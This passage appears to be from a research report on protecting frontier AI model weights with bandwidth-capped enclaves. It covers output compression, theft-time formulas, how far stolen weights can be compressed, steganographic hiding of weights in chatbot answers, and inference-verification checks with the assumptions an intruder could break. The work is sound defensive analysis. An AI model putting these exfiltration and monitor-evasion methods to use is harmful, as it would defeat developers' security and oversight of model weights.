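Training one model across several sites requires far larger transfers. In the usual method, each site has a copy of the model and works on its own share of the training data. At each step, it calculates a gradient, a set of numbers showing how to adjust every weight. The sites have to combine their gradients before the next step to keep their copies identical.

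A gradient has one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's example, a model has 671 billion weights and each number takes two bytes, so 1.34 TB must be both sent and received at each step. They consider ten seconds a reasonable length for a step. The 10-megabit link would need more than 12 days to send the gradient, over 100,000 times as long.

Some training methods need much less communication between sites. In DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", each site trains alone for many steps and then exchanges a single combined update with the others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used it to train a model with 8 billion weights on two machines that exchanged updates every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic between the machines from over 10 TB to about 100 GB.

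Such a saving would still be far too small for an enclave. With ten-second steps, sites training the larger model would exchange 1.34 TB every 83 minutes, which requires more than 2 gigabits per second in each direction. Over the 10-megabit link, they could exchange updates only once every 107,000 steps. Some methods communicate even less, but as long as each update is about as large as the weights, a link that can send an update every hour can also send a stolen model in an hour.

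The draft standard requires encrypted drives for such transfers. A drive that carries a 1.34 TB update to another site each day moves an average of 124 megabits per second, 12 times the capacity of the optical link, but it also adds its own risk of theft.

The long wait between deliveries makes training difficult. At ten seconds per step, a site would take 8,640 steps alone each day, 17 times as many as in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test. The copies might drift so far apart that combining them would give a worse model. Thiergart and colleagues' speculative example of a daily exchange is for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. Reinforcement learning may suit infrequent exchanges better, because the machines spend much of their time generating attempts and less updating weights. Thiergart and colleagues do not cite a test of this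 idea.

Drives are better suited to rare transfers, since a delivery that takes a day matters little if it happens once every few months. Greenblatt suggested training a model in one data centre, with even stricter limits on outbound data, and then physically moving the finished weights to another that runs it. The same method would work for backups and for models that a developer releases to its public service.

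Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether developers could instead connect distant sites securely over a network. They ask whether several encryption devices in series could protect such a connection against the most capable states, and invite proposals for training across sites if not. A fast encrypted connection would make ordinary distributed training easier, but it would also let data leave the enclave without passing through the slow link. The connection's safety would depend on the encryption devices and on the security of the enclave at the other end.

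## Compressing model outputs to fit a slow link

Each token number takes up 17 bits, even when the next word is obvious. After "the United States of", almost any language model predicts "America", so a computer running such a model outside the enclave needs very little information to fill in the word.

A developer can use a language model's predictions to shrink text much further without changing it. The enclave and the outside network each keep a copy of the same model, which is weaker than the protected one and whose theft the developer could tolerate. Both copies predict each next token of an answer, and the enclave sends only the extra information the outside network needs to identify the actual token.

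### Arithmetic coding

The usual method is arithmetic coding, which turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1. At each position, the weaker model assigns a probability to every possible token. The coder divides its current interval into slices proportional to these probabilities and keeps the slice for the actual token. After the last token, it sends a number from the remaining slice. Likely tokens leave a wide slice, which takes few binary digits to identify.

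If the weaker model gave a token the probability *q*, the token costs

−log₂ *q*(token)

bits, a quantity known as its surprise. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token that was certain costs nothing.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the strong model answers "It is Canberra", which we treat as three tokens for simplicity. For the last token, the weaker model gives Sydney a probability of 60 percent and Canberra 10 percent.

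| Token | Probability from the weaker model | Cost in bits | Interval after this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 to 0.5 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Canberra | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.24 to 0.28 |

The total is 4.64 bits, compared with 51 for three token numbers. In practice the enclave sends six binary digits, 010000, because every binary fraction that begins with them lies between 0.24 and 0.28. This number falls in the slice for "It", so the outside computer adds "It" to the text, runs its own copy of the weaker model to get the next set of probabilities, and continues in the same way. A real message would also encode a token that marks its end. According to *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), rounding up to whole digits adds less than two bits to a message of any length.

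A badly predicted token can take more bits to send than it would without compression. If the weaker model gave a token a one-in-a-million chance, encoding that token takes about 20 bits.

### Greenblatt's inner and outer data centres

In the 2024 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt applied this method to a public AI service. An inner data centre holds the strong model, and an outer one deals with users. Both hold the weaker model. A query passes through them as follows:

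1. The outer data centre gives the query an ID and sends both inward. If the answer involves random choices, it also sends a seed, a number from which both sides can compute the same random numbers.
2. The strong model writes an answer, using the seed.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer with the weaker model and sends it out with the ID. The prompt and seed do not have to come back, because the outer data centre already has them.
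4. The outer data centre decodes the answer with its own copy of the weaker model and passes it to the user.

In a weight enclave, the surrounding SL5 Network would take the place of the outer data centre. Thiergart and colleagues recommend processing outputs inside the enclave to reduce their volume. That would cover compression, though they do not mention this method.

The seed matters because language models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones. If three tokens are equally likely, even knowing their probabilities exactly leaves 1.58 bits to send. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) analyses how two parties with similar probabilities and the same random numbers can often draw the same token without communicating. The outer data centre could then often predict which of the likely tokens the strong model had drawn. Greenblatt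 was not certain which coding scheme would best exploit this.

Greenblatt suggested using an open model as the weaker model, or an older one such as GPT-4 if the strong model were GPT-5. The developer would train the weaker model to imitate the strong one. The developer would also train the strong model to write briefly and to depart from the weaker model's predictions only where that improved the answer.

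Users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the inner data centre cannot hold the answer until it is complete. Greenblatt proposed sending about ten tokens at a time for each query in a batch of, say, 128. At one bit per token, each message is 1,280 bits, and a 16-bit batch ID adds about 1 percent. Coding each user's ten tokens separately would use more bandwidth, because rounding could add up to 0.2 bits per token.

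Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the post with Pythia, a family of open models. Roger trained a larger model on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, and then trained a smaller model on the larger model's answers. On further answers from the larger model, the smaller model's average surprisal was below 1 bit per token. The larger model always produced its most likely token, so random sampling did not add to this figure.

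Compression improved when Roger used bigger models with the same gap in size between them. But the post describes the 0.1 bits per token in Greenblatt's optimistic estimate as unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to be more predictable. At 1 bit per token, the books in Greenblatt's GPT-6 example would take up as much space as the model's weights, compared with a tenth as much at 0.1 bits per token.

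### Tests on real conversations

The most detailed measurements come from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Harvard, Cambridge and Anthropic. They compressed real conversations between people and chatbots, using Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, to predict the text. The average compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) was 0.18.

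They then sorted the conversations by topic and trained an adapter for each of ten topics. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model to one kind of text. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. Code improved the most, from 0.28 to 0.10, and role-play compressed best, to 0.05. Even an adapter for the wrong topic gave 0.13 on average. On a second collection of conversations, the right adapters reduced the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10.

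Both sides have to use the same adapter. Rinberg and colleagues built a program that chooses one using only the prompt, which both sides can read. The program picked the right topic only 55 percent of the time but still achieved a compression ratio of 0.10. An enclave could also try all ten adapters and send the number of the best one, which takes four bits.

Rinberg and colleagues measure compression ratios against an uncompressed token of 14.97 bits, or 1.87 bytes, which is enough to give each of the 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary its own number. A ratio of 0.09 is therefore about 1.35 bits per token. At that size, the 115,200-baud serial link could send about 68,000 tokens per second, compared with 5,400 at 17 bits each. If the ratio were measured against the written text, at 4.5 bytes per token, the link could send only about 28,000 tokens per second.

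*Lossless Compression of Large Language Model-Generated Text via Next-Token Prediction* (Mao, Pirk and Xue, 2025) reports a similar result from tests of 14 language models on eight collections of AI-written text. The language models shrank the text more than 20-fold, compared with about threefold for gzip, a common compression program. At 4.5 bytes per token, a 20-fold reduction leaves 1.8 bits per token.

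None of these tests used a shared seed or a strong model trained to be predictable, so Greenblatt's full scheme might do better. However, an enclave would hold a frontier model doing research, and the most valuable sentences that model writes may be the hardest for a weaker model to predict.

### Shorter answers

If users do not need the exact wording, the enclave can shorten an answer before compressing it. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's largest model, solve 90 problems from a mathematics competition and rewrite each solution as succinctly as possible. Compression reduced the original solutions to 7.3% of their size and the rewrites to 3.9% of the original solutions' size, or 3.4% if Opus wrote ten versions and the enclave kept the smallest. Results for programming tasks were similar.

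The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but they reduced the amount of data to send by only about half because their text was harder to predict. Opus had removed phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which add almost nothing to the compressed size.

Shortening also loses detail. To test for this, the researchers hid the final answer in each solution before Opus rewrote it, then checked whether Opus could work out the answer from the rewrite. They acknowledge that a rewrite can pass this test and still be harder for a person to follow, and they did not test the rewrites on human readers.

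### Ten yes-or-no answers

Rinberg and colleagues compressed outputs further with a method modelled on the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to leave the enclave. A full Opus solution to a competition problem averages 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits.

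The questions don't have to use any of the slow outbound link's capacity either. If the enclave has its own copy of Haiku, it can generate the same questions from the prompt. Otherwise, they can arrive over the fast inbound path.

On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, this exchange led Haiku to the right answer 23 to 72 percent of the time on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. But Haiku also had extra time to check its work, which alone might have led it to the right answers, so the researchers repeated the test with Haiku answering its own questions as a control.

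| Benchmark | Problems | Solved when Haiku answers itself | Solved when Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
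| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Opus's answers added at most nine percentage points, and Haiku did better without them on two benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work, which requires no outbound data. The title's claim of "Haiku to Opus" in ten bits is therefore misleading.

Even the small advantage is uncertain. According to the paper's main text, Opus had the correct answers while it responded, but according to an appendix, it relied on its own solutions. In a separate test, where Opus definitely had only its own solutions and a judging model could end the exchange early, Haiku solved an average of 22.0 percent of the problems with Opus's help and 21.9 percent without it. These averages include problems that Opus could not solve.

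Better questions helped on some of the harder benchmarks. When Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers, Haiku solved 51.5 percent of the programming problems and 13.1 percent of the expert questions. This version would send more data out of an enclave, because Opus's questions would have to leave along with its answers. Asking 100 questions instead of ten gave only small, inconsistent gains.

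Yes-or-no answers also cannot easily supply a fact that the small model lacks, such as Rinberg and colleagues' example of the first five decimal places of the square root of 17. They suggest trying the questions first, then sending a compressed rewrite if the result is not good enough, and the full compressed answer if that also falls short. They tested the questions only on problems with definite answers, so the method's value for advice, writing or open-ended research is unknown.

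### Keeping the two copies in agreement

Arithmetic coding works only if both copies of the weaker model produce exactly the same probabilities. A tiny difference can make the outside computer decode one wrong token. That token changes the context for every later prediction, so the rest of the answer becomes nonsense.

Such differences are common because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 extracts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one Apple laptop and tried to decode them on another with a different chip. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files decoded correctly, even though both laptops ran the same Llama 3.1 model.

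Adler and Tang address this by rounding the probabilities so coarsely that both machines nearly always get the same value. If a probability falls close to the boundary between two values, the sender adds a helper bit to signal that the receiver should use the boundary itself. With enough rounding, every file decoded correctly, but the compression ratio for Wikipedia articles rose from 0.07 to 0.21. The same threefold increase would cut the serial link's 68,000 tokens per second to about 23,000.

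A developer controls both sides of its link, so it can instead buy identical machines for both. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that separate machines produced bit-for-bit identical results when they had the same chip model, software, number format and division of work between chips. Changing how many requests a chip processed together usually changed the results.

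Some software avoids this by calculating each request the same way whatever else the chip is doing, but it runs more slowly. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable results cut the throughput of a whole batch of 11 by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a method with less slowdown, which pads batches to a fixed shape. In an enclave, only the weaker model's results would have to be repeatable, so the strong model could run at full speed.

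Identical machines may still produce different results because the enclave, which has the whole answer, can process many tokens at once, while the outside computer has to decode them one by one. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system built to give the same results both ways, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. In the paper's tests, two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, did not always give matching results when the way they processed requests changed, even in modes meant to make results repeatable.

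A 32-bit checksum of the original text would catch any remaining errors, and the enclave could then resend the answer uncompressed. The checksum adds about 2 percent to the size of a compressed 1,000-token answer.

### Computing costs and stubborn material

Both sides have to run the weaker model on every token that leaves. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) reports processing at most 181 kilobytes of text per second, or about 40,000 tokens, on an NVIDIA A100 chip with a model of only half a billion weights. If speed falls in proportion to size, filling the serial link with text compressed by a 7-billion-weight model would take about two dozen such chips on each side. A laboratory with thousands of newer chips could spare that many, but a public service would need far more.

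Developers may already be doing some of this work inside the enclave. Many speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. Greenblatt pointed out that this is very similar to the compression scheme, so the same small model might do both jobs.

Compressing tokens in groups can add only a short delay. A model that generates 50 tokens per second takes a fifth of a second to fill a group of ten. The outside computer then has to decode the group, but a small model can usually do this faster than the strong model generates tokens.

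Compression helps much less with other kinds of data. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used a language model with 70 billion weights to compress speech to 16.4 percent of its raw size and images to 43.4 percent. The common PNG format reduces the same images to 58.5 percent, so the language model's files were only about a quarter smaller. Encrypted files and random numbers do not compress at all. Text also varies. Even with adapters, Rinberg and colleagues compressed Wikipedia text to 14.8 percent of its original size on average, and to more than 22 percent on its least predictable topics.

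### An intruder in the compressor

The compressor is a program inside the enclave, so an intruder who controls the enclave also controls the compressor. The intruder can fill the link with stolen weights instead of compressed answers, but the link still sends the same number of bits per second.

Compression makes such a theft harder to spot on the link itself, because well-compressed text and encrypted weights both look random. Monitors therefore have to examine the decoded text, which may not reveal the theft either. An arithmetic decoder turns any string of bits into text that the weaker model might have written. If the intruder sends encrypted weights in place of an answer, the user receives a fluent reply of roughly the weaker model's quality. An accomplice who receives that reply can recover the stolen data by compressing the reply again with an identical copy of the weaker model.

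Greenblatt expected users to notice if an intruder hid much data in their answers. With this method, users would notice only where the weaker model's replies were visibly worse. Greenblatt also suggested scrambling the hidden data by paraphrasing answers after they leave, but this works only if the intruder has not compromised the paraphrasing system and does not know how it works.

Compressing model outputs slows a thief only if the developer then installs a slower link. With compression, a 9,600-baud link could carry about 5,700 tokens per second, slightly more than the 115,200-baud link carries without it, but copying out the same file would take twelve times as long. A thief can also compress the weights, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines by how much.

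## Choosing the cap: how long a theft would take

The weights' size, the thief's ability to shrink them and the speed of the link together determine how long a theft takes:

*T* = *S* / (*k* × *f* × *R*)

- *T* is the theft time in seconds.
- *S* is the stored size of the weights in bits. It covers only what a thief needs to run the model, so backups and records of past training do not count.
- *k* is the thief's compression factor, the stored size divided by the size of the copy the thief sends. A *k* of 16 is the same as a compression ratio of 0.0625.
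- *f* is the share of the link that the thief can use. It is 1 if the thief can fill the whole link, and 0.1 if nine-tenths of the capacity goes to other traffic.
- *R* is the payload rate, the number of bits of actual data the link carries per second. If there are several links out of the enclave, *R* is their total.

The developer chooses *R* and has some influence over *S* and *f*. The thief largely determines *k*.

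A 2 TB model, probably a modest size for a frontier model, contains 16 trillion bits. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) estimated that Grok 4 is 1.5 to 3 TB, based on Elon Musk's statement that it has 3 trillion weights. Sending 16 trillion bits over a link of 1 megabit per second takes 16 million seconds, or 185 days. If the thief first compresses the weights 16-fold, the remaining 1 trillion bits take 11.6 days.

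| Link | Theft time, weights uncompressed | Theft time, weights compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 115,200 baud | 5.5 years | 126 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |

The table assumes that the thief can use the whole link. The top row uses the serial link's payload rate of 92,160 bits per second. If the thief managed to drop the start and stop bits, the two times in that row would fall to 4.4 years and 100 days.

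### How small a stolen copy can be

Developers routinely compress models to run them more cheaply. The compressed model has to work immediately and at full speed, which in practice limits compression to about fourfold. A thief could compress the model further and accept a copy that doesn't work on arrival, as long as some additional training repairs it for far less than the cost of the original.

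Brown, Rivera and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, published in January 2026. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion 16-bit weights. They then restored it to full size, trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25 percent.

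The original model scored 56.5 percent. The repaired copy scored 55.5 percent after compression to 2.03 bits per weight, 54.9 percent at 1.15 bits, and 48.4 percent at 0.58 bits. At 1.15 bits, a leading method for compressing models that have to run efficiently did no better than guessing. A model with random weights that received the same repair training also did no better than guessing, which suggests that the repaired copy's knowledge came from the compressed weights.

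The paper's headline figure of 16-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" is based on the result at 1.15 bits. Sixteen divided by 1.15 is 13.9, so the measured factor is closer to 14. The loss was also larger when measured on ordinary web text, where the repaired model's probability for the actual next token was, on average, about a third lower than the original's.

The score of a larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell further, from 70.5 percent to 65.5 at 3.01 bits per weight, 61.2 at 2.26 bits and 48.5 at 1.52 bits. The 1.52-bit copy was about a tenth of the original size and had lost roughly half of the original's advantage over guessing. But the researchers repaired this model with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as before, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one just needed more repair.

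Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. When they compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, a factor of 160, the restored weights were still numerically close to the originals, but the researchers lacked the resources to test whether the restored model could do anything useful. Overall, they conclude that weights are 10 to 100 times more compressible than standard practice suggests, provided the thief accepts a costly recovery. The tests of working models support the lower end of that range. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika from 2024, gave a figure of "up to" 16.

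A *k* of 16 is therefore a reasonable planning figure for weights stored at 16 bits each, though it is neither a proven worst case nor a result for a frontier model. It is somewhat more cautious than RAND's advice to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. If the developer already stores the weights at 8 bits each, a copy at 1.15 bits per weight gives a *k* of only 7. It is safer to multiply the number of weights by the fewest bits per weight at which a copy might still be useful, because the result does not depend on the developer's storage format.

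A developer can try to make its weights harder to compress, but so far this has helped little. Compression exploits correlations within the weights, so Brown and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty on those correlations. This made the model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, so a theft that would have taken ten days would take at most eleven.

### Whether anyone would notice a full link

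*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* assumes that an AI company sends out 1 TB of text per day and that its model is 1 TB, so a thief would need one day to steal it. A reader objected that the thief would have to use the whole link, leaving every customer without answers for that day, and someone would surely notice. In the reader's view, the share of the link a thief could actually use depends on how much spare capacity it has for busy periods and how long an obvious attack can continue before anyone acts.

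The post treats the cap as a backstop. It accepts that taking more data raises a thief's risk of detection, but if the thief can take the whole model in one operation, detection comes too late to stop the theft.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the link. Over 10 megabits per second, a thief with a 16-fold compressed copy of the 2 TB model needs 28 hours of the full link. If real traffic fills 30 percent of the link on average, the thief could send only when it would otherwise be idle and finish in 40 hours without delaying users' answers. A traffic meter outside the enclave would show the link suddenly busy all night, but someone would have to look at it and respond within two days.

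Spare capacity therefore helps the thief as well as the users. A developer can reduce it by installing a slower link and letting answers queue at busy times, since AI agents can tolerate delays better than people can. On a nearly full link, stolen data has to displace real answers, which strengthens the reader's objection.

If a cap has to work without detection, as in the draft SL5 standard, the safe value of *f* is 1. Choosing a lower value means assuming that somebody is watching or that the thief is afraid of being seen.

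### Hiding data inside real answers

A cautious thief might hide the weights in answers that look normal, a practice called steganography. Brown and colleagues worked through an example with a public chatbot that has 100 million daily users. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, each of which receives ten pages of text per day, and a tenth of the bits in those answers carry stolen data. The stolen data then makes up 0.02 percent of the chatbot's total text output.

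With these figures, an uncompressed model of 3.6 TB would take 6,000 days to steal, or 188 days if compressed 32-fold. If each account also received one image per day, stealing the compressed model would take less than four days. Adding half an hour each of audio and video would reduce that to about seven minutes. The same share of a much larger output carries far more data, so the type of output a service sells can matter more than how well the thief compresses the weights.

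A developer can reduce *f* by checking that the answers came from the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) describes such a check. A model's random choices follow from a seed, so anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can work out what the answer should have been.

The check works as follows:

1. A gateway records every prompt, answer and seed.
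2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. The server runs the same model over each recorded prompt and answer, and calculates how likely the model was to produce each token with that seed.
4. If too many tokens are implausible, security staff investigate.

The server can process the whole answer at once, which is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it again token by token. It also needs only a small sample of answers. If 1 percent of answers contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

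Small rounding differences between machines prevent an exact match. In the researchers' experiments, about 2 percent of tokens could legitimately have come out differently. A thief can hide data without raising an alarm only in those tokens. If the check would accept either of two tokens at some position, the thief can encode one bit there.

Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit for any attack of this kind, rather than simulating particular attacks. They counted the tokens that the check would accept at each position and added up the bits a thief could encode by choosing among them. They tested four open models of 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5 percent of what a thief could send if free to choose every token. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model over a channel that carries about 1 TB per day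 would take more than 200 days instead of one. The calculation leaves out compression of the weights, which at a *k* of 16 would cut the 200 days to 12 or 13.

The paper gives two different false-positive rates. Its abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while its introduction puts it at 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. At 1 percent of tokens, an honest answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten false alarms. At 0.01 percent, only about one such answer in ten would contain any.

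The 0.5 percent limit also assumes that tokens cross the link uncompressed. A freely chosen token can carry about 16 bits, so under this limit the thief can hide roughly 0.08 bits per token. If the enclave compresses its answers to 1.35 bits per token, as in the best tests on real conversations, those 0.08 bits make up about 6 percent of the traffic, which raises *f* from 0.005 to about 0.06. Stealing the 2 TB model over a link of 1 megabit per second, with a *k* of 16, would then take a little over six months.

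### What the check depends on

An intruder can defeat the check by controlling any of several things. Rinberg and colleagues assume that:

- the verification server runs its code faithfully and does not itself leak the weights;
- the records of prompts, answers and seeds are complete, and nobody can alter them;
- the intruder cannot predict or influence which answers the server will check;
- the intruder cannot choose the seeds;
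- nothing leaves by another route, such as the timing of messages, and every outgoing message belongs to a recorded prompt.

These assumptions are hard to meet in a weight enclave. The verification server has to run the protected model, so it needs its own copy of the weights and must also be inside an enclave. An intruder who controls every machine in that enclave also controls the check. The researchers suggest giving the server separate hardware and software, maintained by a separate team, and letting it send out little more than its verdicts. This is easier than protecting the main machines the same way, because the server does not have to be fast.

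Busy commercial systems may also allow more hidden data than the test machines did. When the researchers sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5 percent of the points examined. With a Llama model on their own machines, the figure was 0.2 percent. Their main tests did not cover speculative decoding, and some versions of it would let a thief hide more data.

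Much of what leaves a research enclave would not be a model's exact words. For example, software inside the enclave might turn 10,000 answers into a page of statistics. To check that page, the verification server has to repeat the processing as well as run the model. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a more general version of this check for inspecting compliance with AI agreements. An inspector's device records commitments to all the encrypted traffic, and the data centre's operator must then show that randomly chosen outputs follow from permitted computations on the recorded inputs.

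A developer could use such a check to catch patient thieves but still set *R* as though the check did not exist. The theft would then take at least the calculated time even if the check failed, and much longer if it worked.

### Comparing the theft time with the time to detection

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts by what the defender can do about them. A fast theft ends before anyone can intervene. A theft that takes days or weeks gives security staff a chance to find and stop it, and one that takes months or years may end after the model has lost its value. In the table, a compressed theft takes less than three hours over 100 megabits per second and four months over the serial link.

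Security companies measure dwell time, which is how long intruders stay in a network before anyone discovers them. *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, puts the median at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, based on more than 500,000 hours of the company's investigations. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean operatives who took jobs as IT workers.

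State-sponsored intruders, the main target of the physical cap, stay much longer. Endigest, which publishes automated summaries of company blogs, gives an average of 122 days for espionage and the North Korean cases. Google Cloud (2026) reports nearly 400 days for some intrusions with BRICKSTORM, malware that hides in network equipment. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by then most would have lost the records of how the intrusion began.

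These figures exclude intrusions that nobody discovered. They also measure time from the break-in, but the theft can begin only once the intruder reaches the weights, which may take weeks. A weight enclave should be easier to watch than an ordinary company network because it runs only approved programs and has few ways out, but there are no public statistics on enclaves.

Brown and colleagues combine the two times in a simple formula. If the defender has the same chance *p* of discovering the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability

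(1 − *p*)^*T*

where *T* is in days. They assume a *p* of 0.1 percent, at which half of all thefts would go undiscovered for almost two years. A median of 14 days corresponds to a *p* of about 4.8 percent. At that rate, an uncompressed theft of the 2 TB model over 1 megabit per second, which takes 185 days, would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. The compressed theft, at 11.6 days, would succeed 56 percent of the time. With a median of 122 days, the chances would be 35 and 94 percent.

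A constant daily chance of detection is a simplification, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the extra risk from sending data faster. The comparison still shows why a developer should not base a cap on the size of the uncompressed weights. The 1-megabit link looks safe against the median intruder if *k* is 1, but if *k* is 16, the intruder has a roughly even chance of completing the theft.

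### Comparing it with how long the weights stay valuable

If nobody ever discovers the intruder, the cap has to be low enough that stealing the weights takes longer than they stay valuable. The release of an equally capable model whose weights anyone can download is one sign that the original weights have lost their value.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model for hacking and other cyber tasks was six to seven months behind closed models.

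Four to seven months is probably too short a target for the models that a weight enclave would hold. Epoch AI compares released models, whereas an enclave may hold one that its developer has used only internally for months. The gap can also widen, and the average gap may differ from the gap in the particular skill a thief wants. A state that obtained a model capable of automating AI research even a few months early might gain a lasting advantage.

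A developer can rearrange the formula to find the fastest acceptable link:

*R* = *S* / (*k* × *f* × *T*)

For the 2 TB model, with a *k* of 16 and an *f* of 1, the thief has to send 1 trillion bits. If the theft must take at least 14 days, the link can run at up to 830 kilobits per second. For a minimum of 122 days, the limit is 95 kilobits per second, almost exactly the speed of the serial link. The limit is about 54 kilobits per second for seven months, 29 for 400 days, and 16 for two years. RAND's tentative cap of 5 percent of the weights per year comes to 25 kilobits per second for this model. At that speed, stealing the compressed weights would take 15 months.

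These limits are low compared with the traffic an enclave needs. The enclave with 10,000 chips in the earlier example needed about 5 megabits per second, or about 400 kilobits per second after compressing the text. At 400 kilobits per second, stealing the compressed weights would take 29 days, which is twice the median dwell time but much less than the stay of a skilled espionage group. To make the theft take two years, the developer would have to cut outbound traffic by another factor of 25 or protect a model 25 times as large.

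### The open thresholds in the SL5 standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires a cap suited to the model's size and the adversary. It does not specify what compression factor to assume, what share of the link a thief might use, or how long a theft would have to take.

Developers could therefore interpret the requirement very differently. One might assume that a thief would take the weights uncompressed over 14 days, and cap the link for its 2 TB model at 13 megabits per second. Another, with a model of the same size, might assume 16-fold compression and a theft time of two years, and set the cap at 16 kilobits per second. Both could describe their caps as calibrated to the size of the model and the threat, though the first link would be more than 800 times as fast as the second.

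The standard describes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such a group could wait several months for a theft to finish and could afford to repair a heavily compressed copy, which is a reason to choose the slower link. The draft would be easier to apply if it specified a minimum theft time and a number of bits per weight, and let developers calculate the link speed from them.

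The right cap also depends on the model's size. If an enclave holds several protected models, the cap must be based on the smallest, because a link that would take two years to transfer a 2 TB model could transfer a 200 GB model in about ten weeks. A larger successor would justify a faster link, but the developer would have to remove the older model from the enclave before installing the faster link.

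### Where the calculation fails

Some valuable sets of weights are small. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers an organisation that runs an open model with its own private adapter. Adapters commonly take up 10 to 200 MB. At a limit of 1 GB per day, a 100 MB adapter could be stolen in 2.4 hours. Over the serial link, stealing an adapter would take between 14 minutes and five hours, depending on its size, even without compression.

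Making the theft of a 100 MB adapter take a year would require a cap of 25 bits per second, or about three tokens every two seconds at 17 bits each. That is too slow for any useful enclave. An adapter is useless without the model it modifies, so if that model is secret and stays in the enclave, the slow link protects both. If the model is public or a thief already has it, the adapter needs other protection. A minor update to a stolen model could pose the same problem if the changes fit in a small file.

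The formula also assumes that a thief needs all of the weights. Brown and colleagues similarly assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. But RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough in some designs. If so, every time in the table should be divided by four, and the compressed theft over 1 megabit per second would take less than three days. Before using the formula, a developer should find out whether a fraction of its own model still works.

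The longer a theft takes, the more likely the weights are to change before it ends. If the developer retrains the model halfway through, the thief is left with halves of two different models. Brown and colleagues tested a defence in which the server regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. They found that a thief could easily undo the rearrangement of a single layer, but that recovering all the layers at once was much harder. The method might therefore lengthen a theft, but a developer cannot yet say by how much.

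The calculation is least reassuring for a service with many customers. The post's example of 1 TB of text per day requires a link of about 93 megabits per second. Compressing the answers to a tenth of their size would allow a link ten times slower and extend the theft from one day to ten. But the post's figures leave out the thief's own compression, which at a *k* of 16 would cut the ten days to 15 hours. The two compressions roughly cancel out, so the theft time again depends mainly on how the size of the model compares with its daily output.

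## Other ways out, and tampering with the link

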